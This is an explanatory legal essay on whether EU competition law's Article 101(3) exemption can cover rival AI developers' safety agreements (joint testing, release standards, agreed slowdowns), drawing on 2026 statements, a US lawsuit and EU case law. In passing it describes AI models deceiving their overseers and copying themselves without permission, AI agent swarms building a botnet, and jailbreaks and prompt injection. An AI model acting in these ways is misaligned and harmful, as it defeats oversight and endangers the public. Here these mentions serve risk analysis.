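# Whether reduced catastrophic AI risk counts as an efficiency gain under Article 101(3) TFEU

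## Article 101 and the AI safety agreements at issue

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule on agreements between firms. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets all four of its conditions, the first of which is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The European Commission enforces Article 101 alongside the competition authorities and courts of the member states.

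The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to discuss cooperating on safety. They might test models together, hold back a model that fails a common test, or agree to slow development. Because the companies are rivals, Article 101(1) may apply to their agreements. The main argument for such an agreement is that it makes a disaster less likely. No EU court appears to have ruled on whether making a disaster less likely counts as an improvement or a form of progress under Article 101(3).

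### The prohibition and the four conditions

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains in detail how Article 101 applies to AI developers. It divides a breach of Article 101(1) into four elements. First, two or more independent "undertakings" (bodies that offer goods or services on a market, which can include non-profits) must have an agreement or something close to one. Second, it must be capable of affecting trade between member states. Third, it must have the restriction of competition as its object or effect. Fourth, its effect on competition must be appreciable. A gentlemen's agreement is enough, even if the parties never carry it out. A company headquartered in California is not exempt if it has customers in the EU.

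The words "object or effect" cover two kinds of restriction. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effect on the market. Hua and Belfield's examples include price fixing, limits on output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay a rival product. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition in practice, which requires a proper study of the market. Both kinds can legally qualify for the exemption, though Hua and Belfield think it is difficult to obtain for a restriction by object.

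The first condition is that the agreement contributes to "improving the production or distribution of goods or to promoting technical or ...". The Commission calls a benefit of this kind an efficiency gain. The other three conditions are shorter to state:

- Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The agreement must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

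Lawyers disagree about which benefits the first condition covers. On the narrow reading, only economic efficiencies count, meaning lower costs or better products. On the wide reading, public benefits such as a cleaner environment or employment can count too. The disagreement long predates AI, and most of the material on it concerns washing machines, factories and energy rather than software.

Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, whoever alleges a breach of Article 101(1) must prove it, and a firm that relies on Article 101(3) must then prove that all four conditions hold. Hua and Belfield report that the Court of Justice requires "convincing arguments and evidence" from the firm. This allocation is awkward for an agreement about catastrophes. If the agreement is a restriction by object, the Commission does not have to prove anticompetitive effects,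 while the firms must produce evidence about an event that has not happened and that the agreement is meant to prevent.

Firms that wrongly conclude their agreement complies with Article 101 can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and customers can sue them for damages that exceed the fine. Article 101(2) also makes the prohibited agreement void, so no party can enforce it against another. This matters more than usual for AI safety agreements, because a promise to hold back a profitable model gives the other parties little assurance if the firm that made it can break it freely.

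### Self-assessment and the rank of the sources

Until Regulation 1/2003 took effect on 1 May 2004, firms could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption, which only the Commission could grant. Since then, no prior decision has been needed, and an agreement is lawful if it meets the four conditions and unlawful from the start if it doesn't. Firms assess their own agreements, usually with lawyers and economists, and learn whether they were right only if an authority investigates or somebody sues.

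This explains why Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says that the heads of AI companies can ask the US government for an antitrust waiver but that Europe has none to give. Europe does lack a waiver that firms are entitled to apply for, but the Commission has two more limited options. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows it to declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not prohibit an agreement, though it did not use this power in the regulation's first twenty years. It can also answer a novel question in an informal guidance letter, but such a letter does not bind a court.

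A firm that assesses its own agreements needs to know which texts it can safely rely on, because they differ in authority. The Treaty ranks highest, and the EU courts (the General Court and, above it, the Court of Justice) make the final decision on what it means. Commission decisions in individual cases rank next. They bind the firms to which the Commission addresses them, and national courts may not contradict them, but the General Court can annul them.

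Commission guidelines rank lower. The most relevant here are the 2004 Guidelines on the exemption, which explain how the Commission will apply the four conditions. Publishing guidelines limits the Commission's discretion, and a firm can challenge the Commission in court if it departs from them without good reason. The EU courts, national authorities and national courts remain free to read the Treaty differently. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a Commission notice on minor agreements did not bind national authorities or courts.

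National authorities come last in this order. They apply Article 101 in their own countries, and some have taken a generous view of public benefits, but a lenient national authority cannot protect a firm from the Commission. Much of the argument over the first condition is in effect about which sources rank higher, because supporters of the narrow reading rely on the 2004 Guidelines and supporters of the wide reading cite judgments and older decisions.

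### Catastrophic AI risk and three agreements

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that an AI system causes death or damage on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US antitrust law, gives examples of both: models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that deceive the people who oversee them or copy themselves without permission. Felstead also includes weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. These are better seen as possible causes of a catastrophe, since most jailbreaks don't lead to one.

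In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a more specific scenario. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He pointed to a swarm that had already breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cost estimate is useful to a competition lawyer, but Constantin reports no probability, which a claim under Article 101(3) would need.

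Felstead argues that firms need to agree with each other to reduce such a risk, rather than each taking more care alone, because they face a collective action problem. A firm that spends time and money on safety may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival that does not. Each firm might prefer that all of them were careful, but each has a reason not to go first. Hua and Belfield describe the same mechanism as a race in which the size of the prize tempts developers to trade safety for speed. If this account is correct, an agreement can achieve something that separate decisions cannot. If instead customers punish unsafe products, or regulation already makes firms take enough care, the agreement adds less and the case for exempting it weakens. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made roughly the first of these objections in September, when he wrote that competition already gives labs an incentive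 to build safely.

Three agreements will serve as running examples.

Under the **joint testing agreement**, rival developers test models together and share incident reports, but each remains free to release what it likes. Parts of this already exist. Felstead cites a 2025 pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement the same year.

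Under **the release standard**, rival developers agree not to release a model that fails a common safety test, such as a test of how much the model helps a novice trying to make a pathogen. They still compete on everything else, but buyers go without a failing model or wait until its developer has fixed it. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes both parts of this agreement, common safety standards and a pause once a model crosses a danger threshold.

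In an **agreed delay**, rival developers agree to slow the growth of their models' capabilities or cap them. This goes further than the release standard because it applies even when no one has found a fault in a particular model. It also comes closest to the output limits that competition authorities treat as restrictions by object.

EU law already requires some of this from each firm separately. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An agreement's benefits therefore count only if they go beyond what the parties would achieve by complying with Article 55, and a joint testing agreement that only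 repeated those duties would not reduce risk any further.

### Three different benefits

Under the first condition of Article 101(3), "safety" covers at least three benefits, though defenders of these agreements tend to speak of it as one. Some of these benefits fit the condition more easily than others.

The most obvious benefit of these agreements is cheaper safety work. If five developers each build a test for dangerous biological knowledge, they duplicate much of the work. If they build it once together, or pool the computing power that testing requires, they save money and a small developer can afford tests that it would otherwise skip. This is an ordinary cost saving, so it counts as an efficiency gain even under the narrow reading of Article 101(3).

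A safety agreement can also give the buyer a safer product. A bank that connects a model to its customer records wants the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. If joint testing exposes a weakness and the developer fixes it, the bank gets a better product. This benefit counts even under the narrow reading, which covers quality as well as price.

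The remaining benefit is averted harm to people who do not buy AI products. The victims of the botnet Amodei describes would include hospitals and shopkeepers who had never paid for an AI model, and an engineered disease would infect people whether or not they subscribed to one. A benefit that reaches a section of society and not only the product's buyers is a collective benefit, which the narrow and wide readings treat differently. Buyers share in it as members of the public, but their share as buyers is a small part of the total.

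The buyer's interest and the public's can also conflict. A safeguard that makes a model refuse questions about dangerous viruses protects everyone, but it makes the model worse for a paying virologist with a good reason to ask. An agreed delay creates this conflict for every subscriber, because they all wait longer for a better model. Showing that an agreement produces a safer product therefore does not establish that averting a catastrophe counts as the same kind of benefit.

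How far each agreement can claim each benefit is a matter of judgement, but a rough assignment looks like this:

| Agreement | Cheaper safety work | Safer product for the buyer | Averted harm to people who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing agreement | Strong: shared tests and computing power | Yes, if developers repair what the tests find | Yes, on the same proviso |
| Release standard | Modest: one common test | Yes, for faults that the test detects | Yes, for dangers that the test detects |
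| Agreed delay | Little or none | Only if developers spend the time on safeguards | The main claim |

An agreed delay has the strongest need for an exemption but the fewest benefits that count under the narrow reading, because almost its only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. A joint testing agreement might meet the first condition on cost savings alone, without anyone having to decide whether averted catastrophe counts.

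### How the question became practical in 2026

For some years this was a subject for academic papers. Then, in July 2026, more than a thousand people who worked at AI labs asked for a mechanism to pace development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior staff, in a July statement, described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and called on government to support a global effort.

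On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow, but not stop, improvements in its models' capabilities. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, who would have desks, badges and the right to publish their findings. He also asked the US government to mediate safety talks between rivals or at least permit them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the essay as saying the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That wording would cover talks in a joint testing agreement more readily than an agreed delay.

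Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He disagreed with Amodei about the law, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, comparing this to how airlines and manufacturers cooperate on air safety. Kitson also mentions a bill by the US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited antitrust exemption. It would cover sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, so it would not cover an agreed delay.

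Within a week, on 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies by Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They also allege that the slowdown would reduce the value of the services subscribers pay for. It is far from obvious that an essay and three approving replies constitute an agreement.

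The suit rests on US law, under which judges condemn some agreements outright and weigh the harms and benefits of others, so it settles nothing about Article 101. But its two main arguments have close counterparts in EU law. A European court would consider the claim that subscriptions lose value under the second condition of Article 101(3), which requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs also say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In EU law, this argument would challenge the agreement's indispensability, and the firms would have to answer it with evidence that the race is real.

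Proposals for an agreed delay have since become more specific. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had put almost the same case to a panel of contributors, asking whether a coordinated slowing of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

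In Europe, the politics has moved faster than the law. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that if the technology's developers think it is time to slow down, "then we should be too" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026) pledges to bring the main labs together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts "to pace the frontier". Judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust official said a day after the speech that competition itself reduces AI risk. On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing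 would change the legal position, because firms do not need an agreement with each other to obey a statute.

None of these statements is a decision under Regulation 1/2003, and a firm could not rely on von der Leyen's speech as an exemption. Constantin noted on 12 September that nobody had asked Brussels for clearance. By early December there appears to have been no EU complaint or filing about an AI safety agreement, no Commission guidance on how Article 101 applies to one, and no report that the promised meeting with the labs had happened.

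## Deciding whether the exemption is needed at all

Lawyers for a developer that wants to sign one of these agreements first ask whether it breaches Article 101(1), because an agreement that does not breach the prohibition needs no exemption. An agreement may fall outside the prohibition because it does not restrict competition, or because it pursues a public-interest aim in a way that the Court of Justice accepts. In either case, nobody has to decide whether a lower risk of catastrophe is an efficiency gain.

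### Joint testing and the release standard under the 2023 Guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines, contain the most detailed official advice on agreements between rivals. They have chapters on research, information exchange, standards and sustainability, but none on safety. If an agreement combines several kinds of cooperation, the Commission uses the chapter that covers the agreement's "centre of gravity", which depends on where the cooperation starts and how far the parties merge their work.

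A joint testing agreement probably counts as research. The Commission says research agreements rarely restrict competition unless the parties also produce, license or market the results together, and in this example each developer decides for itself what to release. The Commission also sees little risk in projects that the parties could not carry out alone. This second point would help a small developer that lacks the computing power for dangerous-capability tests, but it would not help Google much.

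The greater danger comes from what the testers learn about each other. Article 101(1) covers exchanges of commercially sensitive information, meaning information that makes a rival's future behaviour easier to predict. The Commission's list of exchanges that authorities have treated as restrictions by object includes those about future capacity, commercial strategy and product characteristics that matter to consumers. A rival could learn from an incident report on an unreleased model what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. But the Commission does not usually treat information as sensitive if it is non-confidential and concerns technical matters of general interest to an industry, such as health and safety. A report that explains how a jailbreak works therefore carries much less legal risk than one that also gives the model's launch date.

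This risk is greater because there are only a few leading developers, and small groups of firms can coordinate more easily. The Commission suggests precautions, such as passing the information through an independent trustee or a "clean team" of staff with no commercial role. Firms should also share no more than the purpose requires. If a developer hears a rival's launch plans at a safety meeting, authorities presume that it will use the information unless it openly objects or reports the disclosure.

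With these precautions, a joint testing agreement probably does not restrict competition. In 2021, Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation and similarly concluded that none should raise serious concerns if companies structured them carefully. Their conclusion is more convincing for joint testing than for an agreed delay.

The release standard is harder to classify. According to the Commission, a standard generally does not restrict competition if all competitors can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the result on fair terms and nobody has to comply. The release standard cannot meet the last condition, because its purpose is to bind the developers that sign it. The Commission warns that an obligation to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk to competition and can sometimes be a restriction by object. It cites an old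 decision about Philips, whose licensees had promised to make only video recorders and cassettes that used the Philips system.

That promise kept rival technologies off the market, whereas a safety test excludes only the models that fail it, and the developer can choose how to make its model pass. The release standard is therefore more naturally a restriction by effect, but the parties could easily make it a more serious restriction. If they pressed cloud companies not to host models from developers outside the agreement, they would come close to one of the Commission's examples of a restriction by object, in which manufacturers press third parties not to market products that do not meet their standard. A test designed to protect existing products rather than to detect danger would be as serious.

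To establish a restriction by effect, an authority compares the market with what it would have been without the agreement. Here, the comparison depends on whether a developer would otherwise have released a model that fails the release standard. If the developer's own policy or Article 55 of the AI Act would have prevented the release anyway, the agreement removes little competition and prevents little harm. The standard restricts competition mainly when it also reduces risk, so developers cannot easily argue that it is both harmless to competition and important for safety.

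### The route through Wouters and Meca-Medina

An agreement that limits competition can fall outside Article 101(1) because of its aim. The leading case is *Wouters* (C-309/99, 2002). The Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that this harmed competition, but held that it did not breach what is now Article 101(1), because the Bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of the profession.

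In *Meca-Medina* (C-519/04 P), four years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers had tested positive for nandrolone, a steroid, and challenged the bans they received under anti-doping rules. The rules restricted athletes' conduct and could exclude them from competition, but they also protected fair sport and the athletes' health.

The test now has three parts, which the European Court of Justice restated in *European Superleague Company* (2023):

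1. The agreement pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not in itself anticompetitive.
2. The means that the parties have chosen are genuinely necessary to achieve that aim.
3. Any restriction of competition that inevitably results is proportionate, which means above all that it does not eliminate all competition.

This route is attractive to AI developers because preventing a catastrophe counts as an aim in its own right. They still have to prove their case, but they do not have to present prevention as better production or technical progress, or show that their customers receive a fair share of the benefit. The Court describes the conditions of Article 101(3) as more stringent than those of this route.

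The release standard would easily pass the first part of the test, since nobody disputes that preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim. Necessity would be harder to show. In *API* (C-184/13, 2014), the Court considered minimum operating costs for Italian road hauliers, which a body made up mainly of industry representatives had set in the name of road safety. The Court accepted that road safety could be a legitimate aim but rejected the minimum costs, partly because other rules, such as limits on drivers' working time, already protected safety more directly.

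An authority could make the same objection to the release standard by pointing to the AI Act. The developers would then have to identify what the Act does not cover. They could argue that Article 55 sets no pass mark that every model must reach before release. They would also need evidence that they are in fact racing each other.

It is also uncertain whether commercial rivals can use this route. The Court says it applies "in particular" to the rules of professional and sporting associations that pursue ethical aims or regulate a profession. Those words leave room for other cases, but a contract between OpenAI and Google is not much like a Bar's rules. The Frontier Model Forum would fit somewhat better because it is an association, but it has no public role comparable to the Dutch Bar's, and its members would be regulating their own products.

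The Horizontal Guidelines offer slight support for a broader view, since the Commission cites *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* in a footnote on sustainability agreements between ordinary firms. But the footnote is attached to a warning that firms cannot escape Article 101(1) simply by referring to a sustainability objective.

### How the sports judgments closed the route to restrictions by object

On 21 December 2023, the Court of Justice decided three sports cases that made the classification of an agreement far more important. *Superleague* (C-333/21) concerned rules that required any new international club football competition to get prior approval from FIFA and UEFA, the sport's world and European governing bodies. FIFA and UEFA could punish clubs and players who joined an unapproved competition. *International Skating Union v European Commission* (C-124/21 P) dealt with similar rules for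 speed skating.

The associations in both cases organised their own competitions, so they had a commercial reason to refuse approval to a rival. The Court found restrictions by object because the associations had no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria to limit their discretion. It then held that the *Wouters* route is not available for a restriction by object, which can be lawful only if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). In *Royal Antwerp* (C-680/21), the Court left the Belgian court to decide whether quotas for home-grown footballers were a restriction by object, but said the same rule would apply if they were.

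The classification probably changed the outcome for FIFA and UEFA. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in the case, had regarded the rules as restrictive by effect. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* recounts that he then thought aims such as equal opportunities and solidarity between clubs could justify the refusal to recognise the Super League. The Court did not weigh those aims under *Wouters* because it had already found a restriction by object.

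Some lawyers think the judgments changed less than this suggests. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues in Chillin'Competition's *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)* (2024) that a restriction that is necessary for a legitimate aim does not have an anticompetitive object. He points to *Tournier*, in which the Court accepted that copyright societies may fix prices jointly when necessary to protect their members' rights. If he is right, AI developers could rely on their safety aim earlier, when the court decides whether the agreement is a restriction by object.

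A reader objected in a comment on the post that the Court had just treated minimum fees for lawyers in Bulgaria as a restriction by object (C-438/22, January 2024), even though the national court had found that the fees were meant to protect the quality of legal services. Ibáñez Colomo replied on Chillin'Competition that parties must always substantiate a legitimate aim, not merely claim it. The reply is reasonable, but much of the objection remains, because the developers' main difficulty is substantiating the aim of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

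The Court was equally strict in *FIFA v BZ* (C-650/22) in October 2024. Under FIFA's transfer rules, a player who ended a contract without just cause had to pay compensation, and his new club was jointly liable for it. FIFA said the rules kept teams stable and competitions regular. The Court found that the rules restricted competition by object, so FIFA could defend them only under Article 101(3).

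A committee of rivals that decided case by case whether a competitor's model was safe enough would have the same conflict of interest as the skating union. Under the sports cases, published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal would make a release standard less likely to be found a restriction by object. The comparison is weaker if the standard binds only the developers that sign it, because skaters and football clubs had little choice but to accept their governing bodies' rules.

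### Good motives and the Irish beef processors

The case that most resembles an agreed delay is about slaughterhouses. In the 1990s, Ireland could process far more beef than its farmers supplied. In 1999, a task force set up by the agriculture minister recommended that the processors create a compensation fund to pay for closures. The ten largest processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in 2002 and planned to cut capacity by about 25%, or 420,000 cattle a year. The firms that stayed would compensate those that left.

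In *Beef Industry Development Society and Barry Brothers* (2008) (C-209/07), beef processors argued that their agreement fell outside Article 101(1) because they wanted to save an industry in crisis and had no intention of harming competition. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims, and that the processors' reasons could be considered only under what is now Article 101(3). It left the Irish courts to decide whether the agreement met the four conditions of that provision. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, its term for the most serious kind.

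*BIDS* therefore settles the stage of the analysis at which a good motive is considered, but not how much weight it carries. It also shows that official encouragement gives firms little protection, since the processors were following advice that a minister had commissioned. The Commission now states that encouragement from public authorities does not make an agreement lawful. Article 101 ceases to apply only when the law requires the conduct or leaves firms no room to compete. A statute imposing a pause would thus give developers protection that von der Leyen's speech does not.

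### Whether an agreed delay is a restriction by object

The text of Article 101(1) provides a strong argument that the exemption is needed. Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of what is prohibited, and a cap on what models can do limits technical development. The Commission treats a research agreement as a restriction by object if its main purpose is to delay new products or restrict technical development, and it took a similar view of carmakers that agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. After *BIDS*, the developers cannot rebut this argument by pointing only to their good intentions.

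They could answer that the agreement would cap capabilities rather than output. The beef scheme would have removed a quarter of the industry's capacity, whereas developers under an agreed delay could sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, and could still compete on price, speed and reliability. This difference is real but unlikely to be enough. The Commission counts quality and innovation among the parameters of competition, alongside price and output, and offering a more capable model is one of the main ways AI developers compete. An agreement also doesn't have to match an example in the Treaty, because the Court made clear in *BIDS* that the Treaty's list of restrictions is not exhaustive (Svetlicinii 2008, *ECJ's Ruling in Beef Industry Case*).

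A better argument is that nobody has enough experience of such agreements to presume they are harmful. The Court interprets the category of restrictions by object narrowly, and authorities often rely on past experience to show that a type of agreement damages competition. Although they have plenty of experience with firms that delay products to protect profits, they apparently have none with firms that delay a product because it might kill large numbers of people. The Commission can reply that it may find a restriction by object without a precedent if the agreement's own characteristics show that it is harmful. It bases this position on cases such as *Lundbeck*, in which a drug company paid rivals to keep generic medicines off the market.

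Developers could also rely on the agreement's context. In *Superleague*, the Court said that a judge must examine an agreement's content, objectives, and economic and legal context, including the nature of the product. If each developer imposes a risk on outsiders without compensating them, the race between developers is arguably not the normal competition that Article 101 protects. However, the Court added that the relevant objectives are those the agreement pursues "from a competition standpoint", and that other legitimate objectives are not decisive.

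The parties can avoid a finding of restriction by object if they prove pro-competitive effects that are specific to the agreement and large enough to cast reasonable doubt on its harmfulness. A safer product might qualify, but the most important benefit, fewer deaths among people who don't buy the product, is hard to describe as a pro-competitive effect.

The Commission is somewhat more generous to sustainability agreements. If the parties substantiate that an agreement's main object is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether it is a restriction by object, the Commission will examine its effects instead. Agreements that use sustainability to disguise a limit on output or innovation are excluded from this treatment. Defenders of an agreed delay could argue that the exclusion does not apply because the delay limits innovation openly, but they would first have to show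 that AI safety is a sustainability objective.

An industry-wide fixed cap is probably a restriction by object. A conditional limit has a better chance of avoiding that classification. The proposal that Altman and Brockman made in November is closer to the release standard because a lab could pass each limit once it had shown adequate safeguards. A developer that did the safety work could therefore move ahead of its rivals. If every developer had to wait until the same date, whatever safeguards it had shown, the agreement would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary limit on output or innovation.

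Article 101(1) can apply even if firms slow down without a written agreement, because it also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but do not reach an agreement. The Commission says that public statements can form part of a concerted practice, and advises firms not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. A chief executive who promises to slow down if rivals do the same is making such an announcement. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is less risky, because it concerns how OpenAI checks its models, not how fast it improves them.

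### Which agreements depend on the first condition

A joint testing agreement should rarely need the exemption if the developers control what they share. If an agreement did need it, the developers' cost savings alone might meet the first condition.

The release standard may or may not need the exemption. If it is a restriction by effect and a court allows commercial rivals to use the *Wouters* route, the developers can defend it without Article 101(3). If the court refuses, they need the exemption. They could argue that safer models benefit buyers, but some buyers would lose more from waiting than they gained in safety, so the developers would also need the averted harm to everyone else to count.

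If an agreed delay is a restriction by object, the sports judgments rule out relying on *Wouters*, and under *BIDS* the safety argument must be considered under Article 101(3). A delay offers almost no other benefit, so it could then be lawful only if a lower risk of catastrophe meets the first condition of that provision.

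## Testing the benefit against the Commission's 2004 Guidelines

Developers who need the exemption must show that their agreement meets the first condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) give the most detailed official account of that condition and are the main text behind the narrow reading. Article 101 was numbered Article 85 until 1999 and was still Article 81 in 2004, but the four conditions have stayed the same.

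### The narrow reading in the Commission's own texts

The Commission set out the narrow reading five years earlier, when it proposed to give up its monopoly on granting exemptions. In paragraph 57 of its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), it stated that the exemption exists to provide a legal framework for the "economic assessment of restrictive practices", and that authorities should not use it to set the competition rules aside "because of political considerations". The Commission also promised that its approach to the whole article would remain "rigorously economic".

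The context of paragraph 57 weakens it a little as evidence. The Commission was answering a suggestion that authorities should weigh an agreement's economic benefits and harms under Article 101(1), and keep the exemption for cases where another EU policy should prevail over competition. It rejected this mainly because it would cast the exemption aside, which would require a Treaty revision. The remark about political considerations was the last of several reasons. It shows what the Commission thought the exemption was for, but not that the Commission had considered the possible public benefits and ruled them out. Few people would call a lower risk of mass death a political consideration, though deciding how much innovation to give up for it arguably is one.

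In the 2004 Guidelines, the Commission treats the exemption as the second half of a single economic test. It values competition because competition raises consumer welfare and uses resources efficiently. An agreement between rivals can do the same if it lowers production costs, improves quality or creates a new product. The Commission reads the Treaty's wording on production, distribution and progress as covering "all objective economic efficiencies". The Treaty mentions only goods, but the Commission applies the condition to services by analogy, so the condition covers subscription access to an AI model.

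The Commission divides efficiencies into cost efficiencies and qualitative efficiencies. Cost efficiencies come from better production methods, combining assets, or working at a larger scale. One of its examples is a truck that costs almost the same to run whether it is half-full or full. Qualitative efficiencies are new or better products, and the Commission says they can matter as much as cost savings, or more.

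In the Guidelines' main example of a qualitative efficiency, two firms jointly develop a tyre made of separate cells, so that a puncture in one cell does not make the whole tyre collapse. The Commission counts the extra safety as an objective benefit, along with the convenience of not carrying a spare. The narrow reading can therefore include safety when it is a feature of the product. A tyre that doesn't collapse also protects pedestrians and other drivers, but the Commission does not mention them, so the example leaves open whether their safety would count.

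The Commission also discusses dangerous products under Article 101(1). A supplier's ban on its distributors selling to certain users might not restrict competition if the danger posed by the product makes the ban objectively necessary for safety or health. An AI developer could use this argument to stop resellers from supplying anonymous customers with a model that can provide advanced biological information. The argument is much less useful to rival developers who agree to restrict each other's conduct.

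### What a claimant must show

The Commission rejects claims that the parties have not substantiated. It asks them for four things:

- the nature of the gain
- the link between the agreement and the gain
- the likelihood and size of the gain
- how and when they will achieve it.

The gain must be objective, so the parties' own opinion of its value does not settle the matter. Savings that come merely from using market power do not count. Firms that fix prices, for example, spend less on production because they sell less, but they have created nothing of value. Under an agreed delay, developers that stopped training more capable models would spend far less on computing power. This might be the largest saving from the delay, but it is excluded because an authority would see it as a consequence of giving customers less.

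The link between the agreement and the gain must normally be direct. For example, the Commission considers the link too remote when parties claim that their agreement will raise profits, which will pay for research that eventually benefits consumers. Developers would make a similar argument if they said that an agreed delay would give them time, which they would spend on safeguards that make later models safer. They could make the link more direct by committing each party to a stated amount of safety work, but an authority would then ask why they also needed the delay.

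A delay also reduces risk more directly, since a model cannot cause harm before it is built. But that gain comes from withholding a product. The Commission says efficiencies generally arise when firms integrate their activities, combining assets to do something they could not do as efficiently alone. An agreed delay hardly fits this description, though joint testing fits it well.

Likelihood is hard to show for any claim about a catastrophe, and how hard depends largely on how the developers define the gain. If they define it as avoiding a catastrophe, they have to show that one would otherwise have been likely. A gain defined as lower risk exists as soon as a developer repairs a dangerous fault, even if nobody would ever have exploited it. The tyre example supports the second definition, because the Commission treated the absence of a risk of collapse as a benefit in itself, without asking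 how many tyres would have had a puncture. The developers still have to say how large the reduction in risk is.

For cost savings, the Guidelines require the parties to calculate or estimate the value as accurately as they reasonably can, explain their method and supply data that an authority can verify. For other gains, the parties must explain in detail what the gain is and why it is an objective economic benefit. The Commission accepts that it is difficult to put a precise value on a better product and that comparing it with a price increase "necessarily requires value judgment". Developers therefore do not fail automatically if they cannot put an exact price on safety, but they face a greater obstacle in showing that the benefit is economic.

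### Two ways to read paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the Guidelines seems to leave room for more than economic gains. The Commission says there that the four conditions are exhaustive, so no authority can add a fifth, but that goals pursued by other Treaty provisions can count "to the extent that they can be subsumed under the four conditions".

On the stricter interpretation, another Treaty goal counts only when it takes the form of an economic efficiency. A machine that uses less electricity serves the EU's environmental goals, but it meets the first condition only because it is cheaper to run. The rest of the Guidelines supports this interpretation, since the Commission refers to efficiencies throughout and defines them by cost, quality and new products.

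On the more generous interpretation, serving another Treaty goal can itself be an improvement or a form of progress. The agreement must still meet the other conditions, but the parties do not have to show that serving the goal lowers prices or improves products. If they did, the sentence would add almost nothing, because efficiencies count anyway. The Commission's footnote also supports this interpretation, since it cites *Metro*, a 1977 judgment in which the Court of Justice gave weight to stable employment.

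Brook (2019), in *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU*, reads the sentence in roughly the second way, so that non-economic benefits can count only if another Treaty provision pursues them. This reading would still be narrower than the Commission's earlier practice of sometimes accepting benefits with no basis in the Treaty. The Commission seems to prefer the stricter interpretation. When the Dutch economics ministry drafted a rule in 2015 that would have counted long-term benefits to society as a whole, the Commission objected that Article 101(3) covers only direct benefits, and the ministry dropped the rule.

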